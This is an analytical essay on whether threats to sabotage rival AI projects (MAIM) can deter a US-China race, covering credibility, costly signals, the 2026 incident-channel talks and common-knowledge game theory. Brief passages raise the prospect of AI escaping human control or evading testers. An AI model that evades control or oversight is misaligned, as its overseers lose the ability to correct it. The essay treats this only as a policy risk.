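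Even on the more favourable count, the threat may weaken with time. A commenter on Delaney's essay calculated that if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that costs a billion dollars to train now would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size much more easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a rival. That depends on who is slowed. If China is six months behind and delays only the American project by six months, it draws level, which may remove the danger it feared. If each side delays the other by six months, as in the exercises, the gap stays the same. Researchers would have more time to make AI safe, which matters a great deal to anyone who mainly fears losing control of it. But this is an argument for slowing AI, and a state can be slowed without being deterred. Hendrycks and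 Khoja's stronger argument is that a rival that keeps racing through several rounds of sabotage and refuses to negotiate has shown how determined it is, so other states can plan accordingly.

### What governments would be willing to do

Because sabotage alone is probably too weak, Abecassis expects states to threaten wider damage, including attacks on things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose winning inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't tie its threat to a line it can't monitor until the inspectors arrive. Until then, it would also have to threaten something else, and governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

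Wider damage is much harder to threaten convincingly. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States could deter the saboteur in turn, and that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear, so even a limited attack on data centres could look like the start of a nuclear war. China has also issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, and American officials might take the next one for a bluff.

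Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that threats to use the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder are believable. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so neither would need much persuading to act. But governments are most willing to use the responses that are least likely to stop a project.

Threatening both sabotage and war can deter a project only slightly more than threatening war alone. Suppose that a state is 90 per cent likely to attempt sabotage, that an attempt works 40 per cent of the time, and that the target loses 10 if it does. If the project survives, there is some chance of a war in which the target loses 900. With *G* at 100 and *R* at zero, that chance has to exceed 9.4 per cent to deter the project. Without any sabotage, it has to exceed 10 per cent, so nearly all the deterrence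 in this example comes from the fear of war.

A threat that creates a one-in-ten chance of war may be easier to believe than a threat to start one deliberately. Schelling compared this kind of risk to standing on a slope that gets steeper, where someone can fall without choosing to. If each side sees that a quarrel over sabotage could get out of hand, that might be enough to deter a cautious government. But the threat works only because the danger is real, so states that rely on it for years run the risk of war that whole time.

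The threat also lasts only until the rival reaches superintelligence, because, as Rehman and his co-authors pointed out, the rival could then prevent an attack. The saboteur therefore has to act early, when its intelligence about the rival is poorest. Rehman's team doubted that such intelligence would ever be good enough to justify a war, particularly with no obvious threshold to watch for, and expected each side to study the other with near paranoia.

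There is some tension between this critique's two claims, that neither government would really strike and that both are on a hair trigger. Both can be true only if governments behave differently in calm periods and in a panic. In calm periods, each side may discount the threat and carry on building. Later, a false alarm may persuade a frightened government to carry out an attack that its rival never expected. That seems quite plausible, and the threat would then have failed to stop the building and still led to an attack.

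### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation almost certain, and argue that four are missing in AI and the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison uses the wrong standard, because MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction (MAD), depends on acting first. The last column below is a judgement of how far that reply succeeds.

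| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does a threat to act first need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable line | A launch | Missing, because progress is gradual | Partly, since a vague line may still deter extreme acts |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can detect incoming missiles | Missing, because a state may hide its progress | Yes |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Missing, because an AI-run attack could imitate another country | No, except to send a warning |
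| Forces that survive a first strike | Very likely | Uncertain | Less, though a rival with superintelligence might disarm the saboteur |
| A response that works | Very likely | Uncertain, because the target can rebuild or move | Yes |
| Control over the technology | Warheads don't launch themselves | Uncertain, because AI might escape control | No, and the lack of it gives states another motive for sabotage |
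| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Missing, because few governments think in these terms yet | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney were discussing attacks carried out with AI, but MAIM forbids building the AI, and it is easy to tell which country owns a giant data centre in Texas. The sabotage is harder to attribute, which helps the saboteur because a victim that can't identify its attacker can't easily retaliate. A saboteur who expects to escape punishment is more likely to act, which makes the threat more credible.

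Acting first has another advantage over retaliation, because the state gains something by carrying out its threat. Sabotaging an AI project delays it, while a country already destroyed by a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying its enemy in return. Strategists worried throughout the Cold War about whether anyone would order such a strike. But a state considering sabotage, unlike the destroyed country, still has everything to lose, and may decide to wait another month for better evidence.

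The reply does not remove the basic requirements of any threat, because a state that plans to act first still has to see the danger coming, and its attack still has to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that MAD has lasted even though several of its assumptions were strained in practice. But MAD had a large margin for error, since a few surviving warheads would be enough to destroy several cities. If sabotage has to be 91 per cent certain, the margin is very small. Their goal for MAIM is easier, though, since it only has to hold for some years while states arrange something more stable.

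### Delaney's estimates

Delaney's personal estimates for his three premises, 70, 60 and 60 per cent, multiply to about 25 per cent. The same figures also imply how likely the other outcomes are:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect an American superintelligence to disempower it | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects this, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
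| China delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

Delaney's 25 per cent is the chance that sabotage slows AI by at least six months and the United States also gives way. He describes it as the chance of the delay alone, but by his definition the second premise holds only if sabotage has already caused that delay. The chance of the delay is therefore 42 per cent, the sum of the last two rows. In the other 17 per cent, China has seriously damaged American AI projects and the United States has refused to give way. Some of those cases might end in war, and in others American companies might keep building under attack.

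He justifies multiplying the probabilities by treating the premises as largely independent. They don't need to be, because he estimates the second premise assuming the first is true, and the third assuming both are. But the multiplication is valid only if he really imagined those conditions when he chose the numbers, which is hard to do. The last two estimates are also linked, because both depend on what China expects. If Washington convincingly promised to retaliate, both would fall, and if each fell to 40 per cent, the product would be 11 per cent.

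The result is sensitive to the estimates even without such a promise. Lowering all three by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising them by ten gives 39. One reader of the essay put the premises at 90, 95 and 70 per cent for mild sabotage, which gives about 60 per cent. The same reader lowered the second figure to 20 per cent for direct strikes, which gives 13 per cent (the reader wrote 17). Another reader thought 70 per cent was too high for the first premise, because China's senior leaders would find the idea outlandish and their own technology companies would keep telling them that they were only slightly behind. The large gap between mild and severe sabotage is probably the most useful part of this exchange, since it can't be seen in a single percentage for "MAIM".

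### The risk of a race without threats

Critics who call MAIM dangerous have to compare it with an unrestrained race, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect would lead to conflict too. They give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Even Mueller, one of MAIM's earliest critics, describes an all-out race as a serious national security risk for the United States in a paper with Frelinger.

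In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include preventive war among five catastrophic risks of a race, and consider it especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's illustration, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out much of the danger, and because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. They prefer cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence.

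Burdette and Demelash point out in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state might attack either to deny AGI to its rival or to secure the advantages of AGI for itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a RAND paper on the same subject in *Import AI 430* (2025) and argues that whether states would go to war over AGI depends simply on whether people believe in powerful AI. He warns that advisers who help officials understand how much AI could change the world may also make them more inclined to fight over it.

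MAIM has the same problem. Delaney suggests, among other things, that people who prefer MAIM to an American race make China more aware of the risks of racing and more worried about them. That would make a Chinese threat more credible but, by Clark's reasoning, also make an attack more likely. Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government feels this fear yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a government that threatened sabotage now might create the alarm it wanted to manage.

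### Formal models

Several writers have tried to settle the argument with game theory. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and the other receives a smaller benefit as the technology spreads. Both are likely to rush if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of rushing. If the risk looks larger, they may still rush, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model does not include sabotage. It is mainly relevant to *R* in the inequality above, because a country that expects a decent share of the benefits has less to lose by holding back.

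Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage. In his simplest game, the United States and China play once, and both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do so. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

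Repetition surprisingly doesn't help, though players who expect to meet again usually have more reason to hold back. One possible explanation comes from applying Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs for racing to sabotage. A country that sabotages first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but only 2 in every later round, once its rival does the same. Restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is always at least 50 per cent. A weapon that could end the contest for good lowers that chance. The exact figure means little, since they chose their numbers only to rank the outcomes.

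Root's result supports the claim that states would sabotage each other by default, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage works. Both sides attack in his basic game, whereas neither would have to if deterrence succeeded.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further and argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Taken literally, that can't be right for any game with a limited number of players and moves, because John Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between moves. A more reasonable claim is that MAIM has no peaceful equilibrium, but whether that is true depends entirely on the payoffs. For example, threats keep the peace in a model where sabotage has a 95 per cent chance of success,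 but not in one where the chance is 40 per cent.

### Crisis exercises

Some exercises at least have people make the decisions. In RAND's 2025 series Day After AGI, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Someone acting as the national security adviser led the discussion, and the group had to recommend a response.

RAND ran one of the scenarios, Robot Insurgency, four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). In it, officials face a cyberattack that they struggle to attribute. A government whose AI projects have been covertly sabotaged would be in roughly the same position.

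The other scenario, Two Moonshots, is about a rival's progress. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each meant by "AGI". These participants played American officials, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would believe an American threat. It does suggest that Beijing would find American resolve hard to predict, since the response could depend on whose definition prevailed in the meeting.

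## Signalling intentions and opening channels

A government that would never act on its red line has as much reason to announce one as a government that would. If the announcement has no downside for the government making it, a rival learns little from it. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. A rival learns more from a costly signal, which has a downside that a state would not accept if it didn't mean what it signalled. AI rivals need to convince each other of both a threat ("we will respond if you cross the line") and an assurance ("we will not harm you if you stay behind it"), and signals that strengthen the threat often weaken the assurance.

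### How a message becomes costly

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its signals credible. It can sink costs by spending resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by making a commitment that will hurt it only if it breaks its word, usually because a leader who backs down from a public promise loses support at home.

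A government can show that it is determined rather than bluffing by incurring sunk costs, meaning costs it cannot recover. Suppose one government values stopping a rival's project at 100 units and another values it at 20, and either could convince the rival by spending 30 on visible preparations. Only the first would gain by doing so, so a rival that sees the preparations can infer that it faces the more determined government.

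Tying hands can also make a state willing to carry out a threat that would otherwise be a bluff. Suppose that responding to a crossing would leave a government 10 units worse off. It would normally let the crossing pass. But if backing down would leave its leader 15 units worse off at home, responding becomes the better choice. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands made war more likely when a rival challenged them. Leaders in the model never bluffed, and Fearon called it a puzzle that real leaders sometimes do. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders usually avoid clear commitments so that they can change course.

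AI makes it harder for leaders to tie their hands by publicly committing to enforce a red line. Voters can punish a president for ignoring a breach only if they find out about it. If American intelligence agencies suspected that China had begun an intelligence recursion, the president could keep their report secret or argue about what "fully autonomous" means.

Chinese leaders have domestic audiences to consider even without competitive elections. Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese nationalism, argues that Beijing can signal resolve by allowing anti-foreign protests, which might turn against the government if it backed down. The government allowed such protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. An AI training run seems very unlikely to provoke protests of this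 kind.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They used four kinds of cost, two of which came from Fearon. The examples below are from their report, but the judgements in the last column are not.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example in AI | Why a rival might still doubt it |
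|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Nobody may notice the breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large testing facilities | A state that planned to cheat could use them too |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres | The state can stop once it has what it wants |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some recovered later | Research into models that people can interpret | The research benefits the state anyway |

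Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also looked at companies. They considered it a costly signal of restraint when Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar, because the company gave up the chance to be first. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman complained to her that the paper's comparison with Anthropic hurt OpenAI. A foreign government would have trouble reading Anthropic's signal, because from outside, a laboratory holding back a finished model looks the same as one whose model isn't ready.

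A message meant for one audience can also reach others. American officials who promote "democratic" AI may reassure their allies but also convince Beijing that the United States means to shut China out.

### Making a threat without ruining the assurance

Cyberweapons are hard to use for public sunk-cost signalling, because a target that sees one can defend against it. A state can reveal that it has access to a network without revealing what it would do there, but it may then lose the access. In 2023 Microsoft and American agencies disclosed that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure networks. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The American delegates took these remarks as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan.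 They had to infer both, so the threat was ambiguous even though the hackers had real access.

A similar foothold inside an American AI laboratory would be a convincing threat. But it would also make any promise of restraint less credible, because the laboratory can't tell what an intruder intends.

Assurance has a deeper problem, which Fearon called the commitment problem. Suppose a state would gain *g* by breaking a promise, and its rival could then impose a loss *P*. The promise is safe while *P* is greater than *g*. Two states with similar AI can hurt each other in many ways, through trade, cyberattack or war, so *P* is large. By definition, a decisive advantage reduces *P* to almost nothing. Even if the government that made the promise was sincere, neither it nor its successor would still have a selfish reason to keep the promise. Ukraine faced the same problem. In 1994, as it gave up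 the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

Before anyone has a decisive advantage, a state can at least show what it currently wants. Andrew Kydd, who models trust between states, argues that a gesture is reassuring only if an aggressor would be unwilling to make it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning a surprise attack on the West would have wanted to keep those tanks there. The equivalent in AI would be to give up something that a state seeking domination needs, such as secrecy about its largest training runs.

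This kind of gesture is evidence of present intentions, which can change. To bind a state later, an arrangement has to leave something important outside that state's control. For instance, several governments could each hold a copy of the leading model, or the model could run only with their joint approval. Both measures would be drastic, and they work by preventing one state from gaining sole control. Neither would restrain a state that already had sole control, so Delaney's doubt about binding promises still applies.

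The United States proposed something like this in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused, but in either order, the side that moved first would have had to rely on the other's promise.

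### Doctrine, evaluators and published limits

A government can easily publish or replace a public doctrine. The doctrine can make a red line clearer, and officials who ignore it later will face awkward questions. But a rival will compare it with everything else the government says. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 quoted the president on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". After meeting Xi in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) Those remarks would give a Chinese official good reason to discount an American promise of restraint.

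Letting outside evaluators into laboratories is a better signal, because the company gives up some secrecy and risks an embarrassing result. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This gave the public more than the companies' word, but Beijing would have less reason to trust tests run by the American government and a close ally. Evaluators whom China trusted would convince it more, but they would also learn more of what the laboratory wants to hide. Evaluation does more to address a government's fear that a rival's AI will cause an accident than its fear that the rival will use the AI against it. Testers can find out whether a model evades human control, but not what Washington would do with a model that works perfectly.

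Companies also publish limits on what customers may do with their models, but they can easily withdraw them. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic's limits lost it government business in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The refusal was a convincing signal of what the company wanted, but the episode gave China more reason to worry, because the American government had shown that it would punish a supplier for keeping such limits. A published limit would reassure a rival only if the government also accepted it and outsiders could check how the military used the model.

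### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. The American summary of the meeting mentioned China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese summary recorded a stern protest against American restrictions. That protest fits what American participants later told the Los Angeles Times, which was that they wanted to discuss risks without bargaining over chips and the Chinese had little interest in one without the other. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office before they arranged a second round, although he and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in the meantime.

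Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos revived AI talks between the US and China in the spring of 2026. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected Google and OpenAI to make leaps similar to Mythos. He said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI.

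By September the subject had moved into the trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, where the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each side could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Bessent's aim of "moving from opaque to more transparency". Trump was less eager. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (AFP, 2026) reports that before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

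At the summit that ended on 25 September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments as the White House. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

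The governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The wording could matter for a red line, because a ban on "super intelligence" could cover only systems far beyond today's AI, as researchers use the word, or ordinary chatbots too, as the administration uses it.

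In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel was still in development. He gave no start date and no procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release. Five days later the Commerce Department tightened its rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

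Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent announced a more specific result on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, carried in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

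The evidence for that agreement is thin. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also described it in two ways, as applying to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". The first would cover a ship's automatic defence against missiles, while the second might leave out most of what autonomous weapons do. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrower reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

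### What is settled and what is missing

By late November 2026 the governments had agreed that there should be a channel but had published very little about how it would work.

| Part of the arrangement | What the governments have announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The channel | They will set one up | A start date |
| Triggers | "Incidents" involving AI, which Bessent calls serious | A definition and a threshold |
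| Contacts | Nothing | The offices, the staff and their working hours |
| Company reporting | Nothing joint | Duties on developers in both countries |
| After an alert | Nothing | A deadline for replying, and any duty to stop the system or share logs |
| Human control of military AI | A spoken account by Bessent and a general call by Xi | A text, a definition of "major" and a response to breaches |

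Analysts have suggested some of the missing triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who follows China, told VOA that one would probably be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce many alerts, since it would include agents that entered a system and did no damage. Under Chan's, a government might not be told about an incident until somebody had been hurt. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

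The word "incident" could cover even more. In comments to AFP published in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether it includes a stolen model or a market crash. China would probably not report that it had stolen a model, though it might well report a market crash.

Neither government can pass on what its companies haven't reported. Triolo says that before the two can agree on when to tell each other about serious incidents, both need domestic rules requiring the large developers to report them. The existing rules don't match. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but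 that rule covers cybersecurity in general and might not apply to AI developers.

Neither side would learn from any of this how close the other was to a recursion. Lonergan, who compares the plans with Cold War practice, notes that they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. Governments could use such a channel to warn each other about a red line, but they would have to set the line by other means.

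### Why each side doubts the talks

Chinese officials have long suspected that talk of AI safety serves to hold their country back. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers. After the September summit, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" but asked for respect, fairness and reciprocity. He wanted the United Nations, where the United States is one of many members, to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

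The chip rules released three days before the Shenzhen meeting added to the suspicion. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to address the negative factors it had introduced. Bessent also added to the suspicion in May when he said that Washington would write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

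The suspicion is reasonable about limits on capability or chips. An equal cap on computing power would leave the country with better chips and models ahead, and China would have to trust its rival to respect the cap. The suspicion is much less reasonable about an incident channel, which takes nothing away from either side. Agreement may be possible on measures that fall between these two. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system. These duties would apply to OpenAI as much as to DeepSeek, so Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss them as containment.

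Americans have doubts too. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid limits. He still sees some value in talks, which could help both governments understand the risks.

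Some of the American scepticism comes from experience with older channels. Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, on the day the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that one side closes to show displeasure is likely to be shut in the crises where both need it most. Chinese officers, by contrast, complain that crisis communications make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

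Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, which fits Bessent's remark in May. This implies that the US could become less willing to talk if China caught up, even though an accident or a misread signal would then be at least as dangerous.

### The comparison with the 1963 hotline

Journalists often call the new channel a hotline, after the link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up following the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, official messages could take half a day to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the coding equipment, and each government promised to deliver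 messages promptly to its leader. Washington and Beijing have published no comparable document for the new channel.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, American carrier aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war.

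An AI channel could serve the same purpose after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. But Johnson commanded his aircraft and knew what they were doing, while a president asked about rogue agents would first have to find out from the company that ran them. The hotline also needed no definition of an incident, because the leaders decided when to use it. A closer model for automatic alerts is the 1971 American-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which required each side to notify the other immediately if an accidental or unauthorised event might set off a nuclear weapon.

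The victim of an intrusion has little reason to believe a message saying it was an accident, since a deliberate attacker would send the same message. The message is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a deliberate attacker would rarely reveal its own operation.

Suppose a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the other side sends an early warning after 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks. An early warning then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50 to 92 per cent, while the lack of one lowers it to 30 per cent. If a company took two weeks to check its logs, its government would have no early warning to send, and an honest mistake could look like sabotage.

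## Common knowledge of the line and the response

A government that warns its rival of an AI accident can't be sure the right people in the rival's government have read the warning. Those people can't be sure what the sender assumes they know. These doubts can lead the two governments into a clash both want to avoid.

### Knowing what the other side knows

Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them announces that the teacher will be late, the students learn nothing new about the teacher, but everyone learns that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses this example to distinguish mutual knowledge, which the students had before the announcement, from common knowledge, which they had afterwards.

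The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how people with finite minds can have this endless series of beliefs. They need a public event that each can see the others noticing, and each has to expect the others to draw the same conclusion from it. The higher levels then follow by logic, and nobody has to think them through. Lewis later regretted using the word "knowledge", because a belief shared this way may be false.

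Robert Aumann gave a mathematical test for common knowledge in 1976. It starts with a list of every situation that one person can't rule out. It then adds every situation that the other person couldn't rule out if any of those were the real one, and keeps alternating between the two people. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation on the list.

To see why this matters for sabotage, suppose that the United States and China each value mutual restraint at 10. Striking a rival that holds back is worth 7, a clash in which both strike is worth 4, and holding back while the rival strikes is worth nothing. The trouble can then start as follows:

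- Each government would hold back if it expected the other to.
- Each knows this about the other.
- Washington doesn't know that Beijing knows. It sees a 50 per cent chance that Beijing still takes it for an aggressor and will therefore strike first.
- For Washington, holding back is worth 5 on average and striking is worth 5.5, so it strikes.

Both governments wanted restraint, and each knew the other did. Telling Washington that Beijing knew of its wish for restraint would only shift the doubt to Beijing, which might strike because it was unsure that Washington had got the message. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

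### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that even a long exchange of confirmations may not be as good as common knowledge. The game's players are abstract, but they could equally be two governments deciding whether to pause their AI projects.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, and only the United States can find out. Each government then decides whether to pause without seeing what the other does.

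| | Both continue | Both pause | Only one pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 2 each | 0 each | −4 for the one that pauses, 0 for the other |
| Real danger | 0 each | 2 each | −4 for the one that pauses, 0 for the other |

If the danger is real, a government does best when both governments pause and worst when it pauses alone. Let *q* be the chance that the other government pauses. Pausing is then worth 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above two-thirds.

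If the danger is real, an American computer automatically sends a message to a Chinese one. The Chinese computer confirms receipt, the American computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. The reasoning then runs like this:

1. If there is no danger, the United States continues, because pausing can't gain it anything.
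2. Suppose China has received nothing. Either there is no danger, which has a 60 per cent chance, or there is a danger and the message got lost, which has a 4 per cent chance. China is therefore about 94 per cent sure that there is no danger and that the United States is continuing, so it continues too.
3. Suppose the United States has sent one message and heard nothing back. Its message may have got lost (10 per cent), or it may have arrived and the confirmation got lost (9 per cent). That makes it 53 per cent likely that China received nothing and is continuing. The chance that China pauses is at most 47 per cent, which is too low, so the United States continues.
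4. Suppose China has received one message and its confirmation has gone unanswered. It is 53 per cent likely that the confirmation got lost, in which case the United States has heard nothing back and is continuing. So China continues.

The same argument applies after the second message, the third and the hundredth, and a more reliable connection doesn't help. If only 1 per cent of messages got lost, the computers would send 100 on average, but the government left waiting for a reply would still think it slightly more likely than not that its own last message had gone missing. Both governments would know about the danger, and know that the other knew, and so on through dozens of levels, but they would still act as if they had never communicated.

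Rubinstein acknowledged that this conflicts with intuition. After 17 messages, most people would expect both sides to pause.

### Ways out of the paradox

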